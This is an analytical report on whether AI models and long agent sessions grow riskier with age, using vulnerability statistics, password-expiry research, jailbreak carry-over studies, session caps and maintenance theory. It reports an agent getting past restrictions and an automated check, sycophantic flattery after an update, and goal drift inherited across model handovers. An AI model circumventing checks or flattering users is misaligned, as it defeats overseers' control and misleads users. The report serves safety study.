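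Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, measured the time from a software release to the first public disclosure of a security flaw in it. They studied 700 releases of 38 popular products (including operating systems, browsers and servers) and more than 30,000 exploitable flaws disclosed between January 1999 and January 2008. For each release, they compared the time to the first disclosure with the time between the first and second.

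In 62% of the releases, the wait from release to the first security flaw was longer than the wait from the first flaw to the second. Clark and colleagues call this the honeymoon effect. The median wait for a first flaw was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Reports of ordinary bugs, by contrast, peak just after a release and then decline.

The effect is moderate. If people found flaws at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer in half of all releases, and the actual share was about half for releases from 2001 (50%) and 2004 (49%). The 700 releases are also not independent, because successive versions of a product share much of their code.

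That shared code provides the best evidence that attackers' knowledge matters. Of the first flaws found in each release, 77% also affected earlier versions. These flaws had gone undetected for the whole life of at least one earlier version, so they were not the easiest to find. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was new to the release as when it was inherited. Clark and colleagues conclude that familiarity with a product shortens the honeymoon, and that reusing old code gives attackers a head start.

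About a fifth of the inherited flaws were already public when the new version came out, so in those cases there was no honeymoon. Including them cuts the median wait from 110 days to 83.

### Old code with fewer flaws

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) followed a body of code instead of a series of releases. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, and traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years to the versions that introduced them. The first version they studied already contained 87 of these flaws. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

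The decline was slow. Half of the original flaws took at least 2.6 years to find, and about a third were still undiscovered at the end of the study, according to a statistical model. The study also didn't measure how hard people were looking, so a loss of interest in old code could explain the same decline. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with time, although newer code was not necessarily more secure when first written.

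Google (2024) reports a similar pattern for memory-safety flaws, a common and severe type, in its Android operating system. If flaws have an average lifetime of λ years, the share still present after t years is e^(−t/λ). With the lifetimes Google observed in Android and its Chromium browser, new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With lifetimes from a wider study of open-source software, the figure is 3.4. Replacing old code because of its age would therefore discard the code with the fewest flaws per line. Because of this pattern, Google's developers left most of the old code in place and wrote new code in safer programming languages, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory-safety flaws fell from 76% to 24% in six years.

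Not all software improves like this. Ozment and Schechter cite earlier work by Eric Rescorla that found no decline in the reporting rate for three of four operating systems. *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution*, published in XRDS, analyzed many projects and found no consistent rise or fall across them, though some had strong trends.

### Learning and patching at the same time

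The two sets of findings are compatible because they cover different periods and because two opposing processes affect how quickly attackers find flaws. Patching leaves fewer flaws to find, while attackers get better at finding them with practice.

The table describes a made-up product whose attackers approach full skill with a time constant of four months, and whose flaws last 30 months on average before developers remove them. It shows the rate of successful attacks as a share of the rate that fully skilled attackers would achieve against the original product.

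| Age of the product | With patching | Without patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 21% | 22% |
| 3 months | 48% | 53% |
| 9 months | 66% | 89% |
| 2 years | 45% | 100% |
| 5 years | 14% | 100% |

With patching, the risk rises for about nine months and then falls for years. An operator who replaced the product every six months with one that had as many flaws but was new to attackers would hold the average risk at about 43%. The patched product's risk drops below that after 26 months and keeps falling, so frequent replacement is worse in the long run.

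Without patching, the risk rises and then levels off, like pattern D in the airline records. In that case, replacement every six months would roughly halve the long-run risk, provided the attackers had to start learning again.

A frozen AI model lies somewhere between the two columns. Its developer cannot edit the weights as a programmer corrects a line of code, but can add or improve input and output filters. If nobody does, every attack that works in March still works in October, and attackers can share it. The number of known attacks can then grow even as new discoveries become rarer, and the software studies would miss this growth because they count only discoveries.

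### What happened when organisations replaced passwords on a schedule

Password expiry is the best-studied case of replacing something on a schedule without evidence of a fault. An organisation makes everyone choose a new password every few months in case somebody has stolen the old one. A stolen password is a hidden fault, and changing it should lock out an intruder who has been reading the owner's email for weeks, though it doesn't help if the intruder did all the damage on the first day.

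Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether regular password changes keep out an attacker who knows an old password. Their university required a new password every three months. They obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 disused accounts and recovered 31,075. For 7,752 accounts, they took one old password and tried to find a later one by making small changes to it.

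If the intruder could test guesses on their own computer, the search found the later password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. On a live login page, which allows only a few attempts, an intruder could get into 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average. The later password was not always the next one, so some intruders could have kept their access through several changes. The sample excludes every account for which the team recovered no password, so the rates for all users may be lower.

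Users also had habits. Among accounts whose owner had already made a small change of this kind, the search succeeded in 63%. This matters for the value of a schedule. Suppose that thieves steal 2% of passwords a month, that nobody notices, and that users change their passwords every three months:

- If every change locks the thief out, an account is exposed 2.9% of the time.
- If every change has a separate 41% chance of failing, it is exposed 6.7% of the time, because few thieves get past several changes in a row.
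- If the same 41% of users always choose a guessable successor, their accounts eventually stay exposed for good, and the average is about 43%.

To judge a schedule, an operator therefore needs to know both the average chance that an attack survives a replacement and whether the same attacks survive every time.

In *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies*, Chiasson and van Oorschot concluded that expiry has a minor benefit at best against an attacker who has no old password to work from. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the password is random and the attacker works through a list of all possible passwords. If the password never changes, every wrong guess shortens the list, so the hazard rises with the password's age, which is wear-out. If it changes constantly, earlier guesses don't narrow the search, and an attacker with time to try a share x of the list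 succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−x) rather than x.

| Share of the list the attacker can try | Success if the password never changes | Success if it changes constantly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 100% | 63% |

Even when wear-out is real and the replacement is fully independent, changing a password on a schedule barely helps until the attacker can try a large part of the list of possible passwords. Adding one random letter to the password would make that list 26 times as long.

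Zhang and colleagues also cite reports that frequent password expiry leads people to write their passwords down or choose simpler ones. The US standards agency's current rules, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025, section *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*), forbid services to require periodic password changes, but oblige them to force a change when there is evidence that somebody has compromised the password. In maintenance terms, the agency has moved from scheduled replacement to replacement based on evidence.

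The case shows that a term limit meant to stop attackers works only if the replacement is independent of what they already know. A new password often fails this condition when a person makes it by editing the old one. A randomly generated access key meets it, so giving an AI agent new keys on a schedule can lock out a thief even where password expiry would not. Whether a new model meets the condition depends on how well old attacks work on it.

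### Old attacks on new models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to bypass its safeguards. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared twelve language models on 3,212 prompts. Only 151 of the prompts (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model. Another 215 (6.7%) worked at most one time in ten on every model. The rest worked less reliably, or their success varied between models. Training a model again in the same way therefore stops many individual prompts from working.

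This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Fifty prompts drawn at random from the set would have a 91% chance of including at least one of the 151 that work reliably on every model. Repeatedly replacing the model does not stop those prompts from working, just as repeated password changes do not protect users who always choose a guessable password.

The study also measured a carry-over rate, the share of prompts reliable on one model that were also reliable on a second. This rate fell most when the two models were built on different base models. A base model is the product of the first and most expensive stage of training, and developers can build several releases on the same one. Using different data in later training lowered the rate by only a further 2.2 percentage points. A successor on the same base may therefore protect poorly against known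 attacks, much as a release with reused code has a shorter honeymoon.

Newer models resist published attacks better. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published attack methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series, counting an attack as successful only if the model gave a concrete and complete answer to the harmful request. Success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within a family. Some small models also resisted the attacks, but only because they could not follow the attacks' complicated instructions.

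Developers may have produced this trend by making their models harder to attack in general, or by training them against methods that were already public. In the second case, the newer models would be in another honeymoon, safer until attackers developed new methods. Testing new models with old methods cannot show which explanation is right.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has had experts test AI models with known attacks and search for new ones. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, dated December 2025 in its factsheet, the testers found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system they examined. But for requests about biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

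*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives the times behind a comparison of this kind. Testers took about ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier model and more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one. They broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, which is an example of carry-over and means the model had no honeymoon in Clark and colleagues' terms.

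The successor in this comparison was far harder to attack than the model before it, which seems to favor replacement. But the improvement came from the developer's work on safeguards, and a new release date alone would not have produced it. Davies attributes safety gains to investment in engineering and found that a model's general capability poorly predicted its resistance to attack. Breaking the successor's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but still about ten minutes for some other kinds of harmful request. If the gains came mainly from filters around the model, the developer could have added them to the old model instead of retiring it.

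None of these figures is a hazard rate. Davies measured hours of expert work, which an attacker could put in on the day of release or a year later. *JailMeter* arranged models by release date but did not track any of them after release. To test whether a model ages in this sense, researchers would need to hold its weights and filters fixed and count successful attacks each month, starting a new count whenever the filters change. These studies don't include such counts, so they cannot show how long a new model's honeymoon lasts, whether patches lengthen it or how soon a replacement would be due.

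### One copy and the weights that all copies share

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model from the same weights, and an attack found on one copy will usually work on the others. Attackers' knowledge of the weights therefore grows with the total use of all copies.

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of revealing a new working attack. A new attack then appears every ten days on average. Replacing every copy with a fresh one each night doesn't change that rate, and each new attack works on copies that are only hours old. A single copy's hazard therefore seems unrelated to its age, but the copies as a group become more exposed as the number of known attacks grows. Only a change to the shared weights or the safeguards can reduce that exposure.

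Replacing a single copy does help when the attacker's advantage is specific to that copy. An attacker may have learned an agent's access key, planted a note in its memory or manipulated it during a single conversation. New keys, a memory reset and a session reset remove these advantages, provided the attacker cannot easily regain them.

Variety between copies would also limit the damage from one discovery. Clark and colleagues suggest research into automated diversity, in which copies of a program differ in ways that matter to an attacker but not to a user. Separately trained models would probably offer some of this protection, since most prompts in the twelve-model comparison did not work reliably on all the models. But training several models costs much more than copying one, and an attacker who could choose among them would look for the weakest.

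### When the world moves away from the training data

Attacks also change, which is a problem for a detector, a program that learns from past jailbreaks to flag new ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared jailbreaks, to simulate which prompts users would choose each day. Different prompts dominated the daily samples at different times, so a detector that nobody updates would face attacks less and less like the ones it learned from. The samples were simulated from votes rather than recorded on a live system, so they are only a rough guide to how fast real attacks change.

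Models that predict events have the same problem even without an attacker. For example, the hospital models drifted as their patient population changed, but this does not show how quickly accuracy usually falls as a model ages. Their loss of accuracy is also an example of error rather than misaligned behaviour.

The value of a replacement schedule depends on how the world changes. If a model loses one percentage point of accuracy a month, replacing it every year leaves it six points below its starting level on average, and replacing it every six months leaves it three points below. If a hospital adopts a new treatment and accuracy drops by ten points overnight, the drop is as large for a month-old model as for a year-old one. The harm then depends on how soon the hospital retrains the model, which would take six months on average with a yearly schedule.

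Retraining helps only if the new data reflect the change. A successor trained on records from before the new treatment would make the same errors as the old model, even if it was released recently.

A hospital that uses a model to predict deaths within 30 days can compare each month's predictions with what happened and retrain the model when accuracy falls, so a fixed term adds little. A fixed retraining date is easier to justify for a model that predicts whether patients will develop a disease within ten years, because the same comparison would come far too late.

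## Reports from deployed AI systems

Companies that run AI models see far more of the models' behaviour than experiments can reveal, but they publish little of it. They mostly publish case reports, in which an operator describes some failures, suggests a cause and lists the changes it made. These reports can establish that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it becomes more likely with age.

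### A model built for very long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access and monitored their use. The model took unwanted actions that the company's existing evaluations had missed.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a technical restriction, but the new model often kept looking for a way past it. In one case it found a way after about an hour. In another it got past an automated check that had blocked it, and wrote openly that it was doing so. OpenAI warns that each step in such a run can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome.

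OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. After it trained the model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer. A new monitor reads the whole run instead of judging one action at a time. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. The model did not always try the same thing again in the replays, so the test was only approximate. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no further serious circumvention.

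### More hours, or more risk per hour

A long run can have a high risk of an incident because the hazard rises during the run, or because a constant hazard has more hours to cause one. A session limit would help only in the first case. Suppose a 100-hour run has a 9.5% chance of an incident. If the hazard is constant, splitting the run into ten fresh ten-hour runs leaves the combined chance at 9.5%. If the hazard rises linearly from zero, splitting the run lowers the combined chance to 1%.

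OpenAI's account mostly supports the explanation that the hazard is constant and the models run for more hours. The company writes that persistence gives models "more opportunities to take unwanted actions", which describes greater exposure. The contrast with earlier models also suggests a difference between models rather than an effect of age, since a model that stops at the first obstacle will not get around it however long its session lasts.

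The finding that memory for instructions declined is the account's best evidence for a rising hazard. An agent that has lost track of a prohibition is more likely to break it, and some laboratory experiments have also found that models follow instructions less well in long contexts. But OpenAI does not report how quickly this memory declined or how many incidents the decline caused. Forgetting is also unlikely to explain why the model got past the check, because the model described what it was circumventing.

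Persistence could also raise the hazard through elimination. An agent that keeps track of its failed attempts has fewer options left to try, like an attacker working through a list of passwords, so its chance of success in the next minute grows. This increase starts when the agent meets the obstacle, which may be late in the session. A reset after half an hour might have interrupted the hour-long search, unless the agent had saved notes on what it had already tried.

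OpenAI used training to address the forgotten instructions, and its monitor stops a run when it finds signs of trouble, which maintenance engineers would call inspection. None of the changes OpenAI describes sets a fixed limit on the length of a run. This approach was reasonable if exposure was the main problem.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

OpenAI had made a more direct claim about age a year earlier, in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). The company wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. The model's weights stay fixed during the exchange, so the degradation is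 in the training's effect on the replies.

This describes a rising hazard within a single conversation, and it comes from the company with the most data on ChatGPT. However, OpenAI gave no failure rates for short and long conversations. People who discuss suicide for hours also differ from those who ask one question, and their messages may change during the conversation.

ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions when OpenAI promised to strengthen its safeguards for long conversations. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. This suggests that training can reduce the loss of reliability in long conversations without a session limit, although the size of any remaining loss depends on how reliable the model is in short ones.

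OpenAI also wanted the model to respond appropriately if someone mentioned suicide in one chat and then started another. A session reset works against this aim because it deletes the earlier mention. The safety updates in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) likewise depend on noticing subtle cues as they build up. For a user in distress, the old context may both weaken the safeguards and be the best evidence that the user needs help.

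### The cap on Bing chat

Microsoft tried a strict session limit in February 2023, soon after it released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to a group of testers. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested this happened because a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

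On 17 February Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Users had to clear the context at the end of each session so that the model "won't get confused". The company said that most users found their answers within five turns. The session cap was a third of the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble.

The session cap keeps contexts short, which helps if the hazard rises with each turn. The daily cap reduces the number of turns in which something can go wrong without resetting the context, which helps even if the hazard is constant.

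Five days later Microsoft raised the caps to 6 and 60, after many users asked for longer chats. It said that "a handful of cases" had prompted the original limit, and that its internal testing would not typically have produced such long sessions. Microsoft also added a counter to show users how close they were to the limit. The caps rose to 10 and 120 on 8 March, according to Digital Trends (2023), and later to 20 and 200. *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (Okemwa, 2023) reported that they had reached 30 and 300 by 1 June.

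Within four months, Microsoft allowed sessions twice as long as those that first caused concern. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* attributes the gradual increase partly to a system of tags that helped the model distinguish its own replies from users' questions and search results. The cap was therefore a stopgap, like the order to switch off the Boeing 787's power every 120 days until new software was ready. Microsoft's posts do not compare the rate of bad replies before and after the cap, so it is hard to say how much the cap helped.

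### Fresh starts for coding agents

Some operators of coding agents routinely restart sessions. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes projects at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, in which hundreds of agents worked on the same code for up to several weeks. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle began fresh. Lin writes that the agents still need "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision". However, Lin also reports that some models drift less than others and that the prompts matter more than the choice of model.

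Anthropic found that long tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 required resets, in which a new agent starts from a structured handoff note. Summarising the old context so that the same agent could continue was not enough. Resets worked better, provided the note contained everything the new agent needed.

These reports are evidence that session resets can be practical and worthwhile. The failures they describe are mostly poor work, such as losing focus or stopping early, and neither company reports that resets made misaligned behaviour less common. At Cursor, the new agents also inherited the code, including any faults earlier agents had introduced.

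### Fixed terms for models

Microsoft's Foundry, a service through which businesses use models from several developers, has the nearest thing to a true term limit for models. Microsoft sets a retirement date when a model becomes generally available, normally 18 months later. After 12 months, new customers can no longer get access, and no customer can get an extension of the retirement date. The model's weights don't change during this period. Microsoft says it retires models because newer and more capable ones replace them. It chooses the replacement only 90 to 120 days before the retirement date because the best option changes so quickly.

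Other providers tie retirement more loosely to age. Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out. For models launched on Amazon's Bedrock service since September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives a date before which a model will not retire, followed by a notice period of six months or 45 days. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also gives earliest retirement dates, about a year after release for recent models, and the company promises at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models and three months' for specialised versions, but may give as little as two weeks' for previews.

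The age at which models leave service therefore varies widely, even within one company:

| Model | Date of version | End of service | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | January 2027 | 30 months |

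OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they retire older models as "safer and more capable" ones launch, but neither gives ageing as a reason. A model can be less safe than its successor and still be as safe as it was at launch. Anthropic's direct reason is that it needs capacity to run new models, and it lists safety risks among the downsides of retirement. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice*, an email about shutdowns in 2026, comes closest to a maintenance argument. It states an aim to "improve reliability and simplify model selection", but does not suggest that the old models had become less reliable.

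OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to retire a model ahead of schedule if an urgent safety problem arises. In that case, they would be replacing the model because of evidence of a problem rather than because it had reached its planned retirement date.

The retirement dates of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o show how little such dates depend on the condition of the weights. Microsoft retired it from its standard service on 31 March 2026 and moved those customers to GPT-5.1. OpenAI plans to offer the same version until 14 January 2027, more than nine months later.

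The University of Florida's *Model Lifecycle Policy* sets model terms by the academic calendar. When a developer releases a new generation of models, the university keeps the old one in its chat tool until the end of the semester. It does this to keep the list current, predictable and easy to support in classes, without disrupting coursework. Programmers can still use the old models through a separate service, which suggests that the university does not think age has made them dangerous. Students can also continue an old conversation with a new model, so replacing a model need not reset the session.

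### The missing hours

None of these operators publishes the data needed to calculate a hazard rate. They describe incidents, but not how many hours their systems spent in service at each age without one. The same incidents can then fit opposite conclusions, as with these two made-up operators:

| Age of the run | First incidents at each operator | Operator A: hours at that age | Operator A: hazard per 1,000 hours | Operator B: hours at that age | Operator B: hazard per 1,000 hours |
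|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 12 | 12,000 | 1 | 1,200 | 10 |
| 1 to 10 hours | 12 | 6,000 | 2 | 6,000 | 2 |
| 10 to 100 hours | 12 | 1,200 | 10 | 12,000 | 1 |

Operator A has a reason to consider a session limit, while operator B would do better to let its runs continue. If a report gave only the 36 incidents, readers could not tell the two operators apart.

Microsoft published a little of the missing data when it said that about 1% of Bing chats had 50 or more messages. If most of the bad cases came from that 1%, long chats were clearly riskier than short ones. But a 50-message chat has ten times as many chances to fail as a 5-message chat, so the risk per chat would have to be well over ten times as high to suggest that the hazard rises with age.

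Interpreting a period without incidents also requires knowing how many hours the system ran. If a system runs for n hours at a constant hazard without an incident, the 95% upper limit on that hazard is about 3/n per hour. To show that the hazard during the second day of a run is below 1 in 1,000 per hour, an operator would need about 3,000 incident-free hours from that day, or 125 runs that each lasted through it. OpenAI's several weeks without serious circumvention could represent much more or much less operating time than this.

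An operator that wanted to estimate the hazard would need to log every run, including the uneventful ones. For each run, the log should contain:

- the start and end times, and why the run ended, such as a finished task, a departing user or a pause by the monitor
- the working hours, turns and tokens, so that an analyst can compare different measures of age
- the versions of the weights, instructions, filters and monitor, with the time of any change
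- what the run inherited, such as a summary or a memory store, and the age of that store
- the time of every reset, reminder or summary
- the type of task and the access that the agent had
- for each incident, when the behaviour began, when someone noticed it, how serious it was, and whether it was a mistake or misaligned behaviour

An analyst could then estimate the hazard at each age using survival analysis. Reviewers would also need to check a random sample of activity from every age. If they looked mainly at long runs, they would find more incidents there even with a constant hazard.

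Even with a complete log, the effect of run length would be hard to separate from that of task difficulty, because long runs tend to involve harder tasks. The operator could restart a random half of the runs that reach ten hours, each with a handoff note, and compare later incidents in the two halves. This would measure the effect of the reset, including any errors caused by an incomplete note.

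## Whether a replacement AI is as good as new

The results on age replacement assume that every replacement starts at age zero. Real maintenance often falls short of this, and Nakagawa (1981), in *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure*, models the shortfall in three ways:

- With probability p, maintenance changes nothing and the unit keeps its old failure rate. Otherwise the unit is as good as new. Nakagawa's reasons for such failures include wrong adjustments, bad parts and damage done during the work.
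- Maintenance takes a fixed amount off the unit's age.
- Maintenance cuts the unit's age to a fixed fraction of what it was.

Removing a fixed amount and removing a fixed fraction have different long-run effects. If an agent adds 100 notes a month to its memory and the operator deletes 60, the memory grows by 40 notes a month without limit. If the operator instead deletes half of the notes each month, the memory settles into a cycle between 100 and 200 notes.

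The earlier example of a unit with k = 2 and a time scale of one year shows how failed maintenance affects the case for a schedule. The operator tries to renew the unit every six months and always installs a new one when the unit fails.

| Share of planned replacements that change nothing | Failures per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.79 |
| All (the same as no schedule) | 1.13 |

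When half of the resets change nothing, the schedule still prevents about half as many failures as a perfect one would. An unreliable reset can even be a reason to reset more often. Nakagawa's cost formula gives an example for a unit with k = 2 whose repairs after failure leave its age unchanged. If half of the resets don't work, the cheapest maintenance interval is 58% as long as it would be if they all did. This assumes that each reset has a separate chance of working, which isn't true of password changes by people who always choose a guessable new password.

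Nakagawa also notes that faulty procedures can leave a unit worse than before, which is more serious. Suppose every planned replacement renews the unit, but some also introduce a fault that causes an immediate failure. With k = 2, the six-month schedule reduces failures only if fewer than 38% of replacements introduce such a fault. With the milder wear-out of k = 1.2, the limit is 13%, and with a constant hazard, even one faulty replacement makes the schedule harmful.

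### New weights in an old context

An operator can change an agent's weights and leave its context in place, for example by upgrading the model halfway through a task. Menon and colleagues tested what happens when that context already contains goal drift. They used the portfolio task of Arike and colleagues, with profit as the goal and pressure to cut emissions instead. They scored drift at step t as

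GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (Sₜ − Mₜ) / Bₜ

where Sₜ is the money in shares that fit the goal, Mₜ is the money in shares that fit the opposing goal and Bₜ is the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, the score is simply the fraction of its money in the wrong shares. It depends only on current holdings, so an agent can return to zero by selling.

The team tested six models, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. When the models started without any history, only GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably. The team then gave each newer model the history from one of GPT-4o mini's 30-step runs and had it continue for ten steps under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse.

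In two further tests, the agent had to cut emissions until the fund reached a target, then return to pursuing profit without a reminder. GPT-4o mini ran the task until ten steps after it should have switched goals, and a newer model took over for the next ten.

| What the new model inherited | Models that consistently recovered |
|---|---|
| 30 steps under pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini |
| 16 steps on the temporary goal, then 10 more | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
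| 32 steps on the temporary goal, then 10 more | GPT-5.1 |

In the longest test, most of the models that failed to recover had identified the right goal. They put new money into profitable shares but did not sell the low-emission shares they had inherited from GPT-4o mini. Part of the problem was therefore the inherited portfolio, which a session reset would not have changed. The wording of the instructions also mattered, since GPT-5 mini recovered consistently from the pressure test only when its instructions stated that existing investments counted as part of the budget.

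Recovery was much better in a second environment, where the agent ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. Its assigned goal was to put insured patients first, but it faced pressure to put the sickest first. Many people would want an agent to abandon that goal, so drift here measures disobedience, not harm. Menon and colleagues scored drift as the number of wrongly ordered pairs of patients divided by the largest possible number, and ran five seeds. After a takeover under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. After a takeover with a temporary goal, standard Gemini 2.5 Flash also failed to recover fully. The researchers suspect that recovery was better because sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

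In another experiment, only the instructions changed, while the weights and context stayed the same. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, was changed to tell it to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning in most runs.

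In the trading task, a newer model held its goal when it started with a fresh context, but often did not when it inherited the old one. A fresh context alone would probably not have prevented drift, because GPT-4o mini had also started fresh and drifted. But results varied a lot between runs, and every takeover under pressure in this task began from the same GPT-4o mini history, so a different history might have produced a different ranking of models.

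An operator also could not have picked a successor that resists inherited drift with a simple test of obedience, and would have to test the handover itself. When a user's message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, yet it repeatedly adopted inherited drift.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, suggest testing a candidate model before an upgrade by replaying old conversations through it. They tried every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, with one model writing every reply except the last and another writing the last. Of the 144 handovers between different models, 34 changed the score significantly, while chance alone would produce about seven such changes.

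Some of the changes were improvements. On a test of following accumulated instructions, GPT-5 nano's success rate was 13 percentage points higher when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5 than when it had written the whole conversation itself, but Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by almost 8 points when it took over from GPT-5 nano. On questions about a passage of text, the new model sometimes stayed consistent with its predecessor's answers even though the passage was still in its context. The errors are ordinary ones, but the results show that a model can pick up good habits as well as faults from the context it inherits.

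Agents also carry saved state between sessions. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how well agents complied with their instructions after pressure. Reloading the same model made no significant difference. Moving the saved state to a different model shifted compliance by 2.5 and 3.3 percentage points in two of three pairs of models and had no significant effect in the third. Agents moved to Gemma tended to behave like the model they came from, while agents moved to GLM behaved more like GLM. How much of the old agent's behavior carries over therefore depends on how strongly the new model responds to the saved state. In AgingBench, the loss of stored facts after a model swap also depended on the pair of models.

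### Faults that arrive with an update

Starting a new model with an empty context and memory avoids inherited faults, but its weights can have faults of their own. The best-documented case is an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

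OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A developer can therefore test each change separately and still produce a faulty model.

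OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. The fault came from replacing a working model, so a rule forcing more frequent updates would have created more chances for such mistakes.

The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* covers 143 changelogs (developers' notes on updates) from five companies between October 2023 and January 2025. It classes 61.1% of updates as potentially increasing systemic risk, for example through new features or wider deployment, and only 4.8% as mainly improving safety and security. These figures describe what the updates were for and do not count faults, and a new feature can be harmless.

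### Successive models on alignment tests

When developers release a model, they publish a report called a system card, which often compares the model with earlier ones. The table covers six releases from 2026.

| New model | Compared with | Overall alignment in the developer's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Opus 4.5 | About the same |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos Preview | Slightly worse |
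| Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | Sonnet 4.6 | Better on most measures |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Opus 4.8 | Better |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Mythos 5 | Better |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better |

Four of the six successors were better than the earlier model, so a newer model is often, but not always, an improvement. In July, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on its automated audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released two months later, reports a slight regression from Opus 5. An operator who switched from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1 would have gained capability but lost a little alignment.

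Overall scores also hide changes in both directions. Mythos 5.1 ignores explicit constraints less than Opus 5 does, but it more readily accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. Anthropic found some increases in misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6 despite the similar overall rate, and found Sonnet 5 slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6 to harmful system prompts. An operator worried mainly about one fault would need the score for that fault.

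A better-behaved model can still be more dangerous. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model its best-aligned by a significant margin, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The model misbehaved less often but, being more capable, could do more harm when it did. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. The replacement formulas only count failures, so they don't capture this difference in severity.

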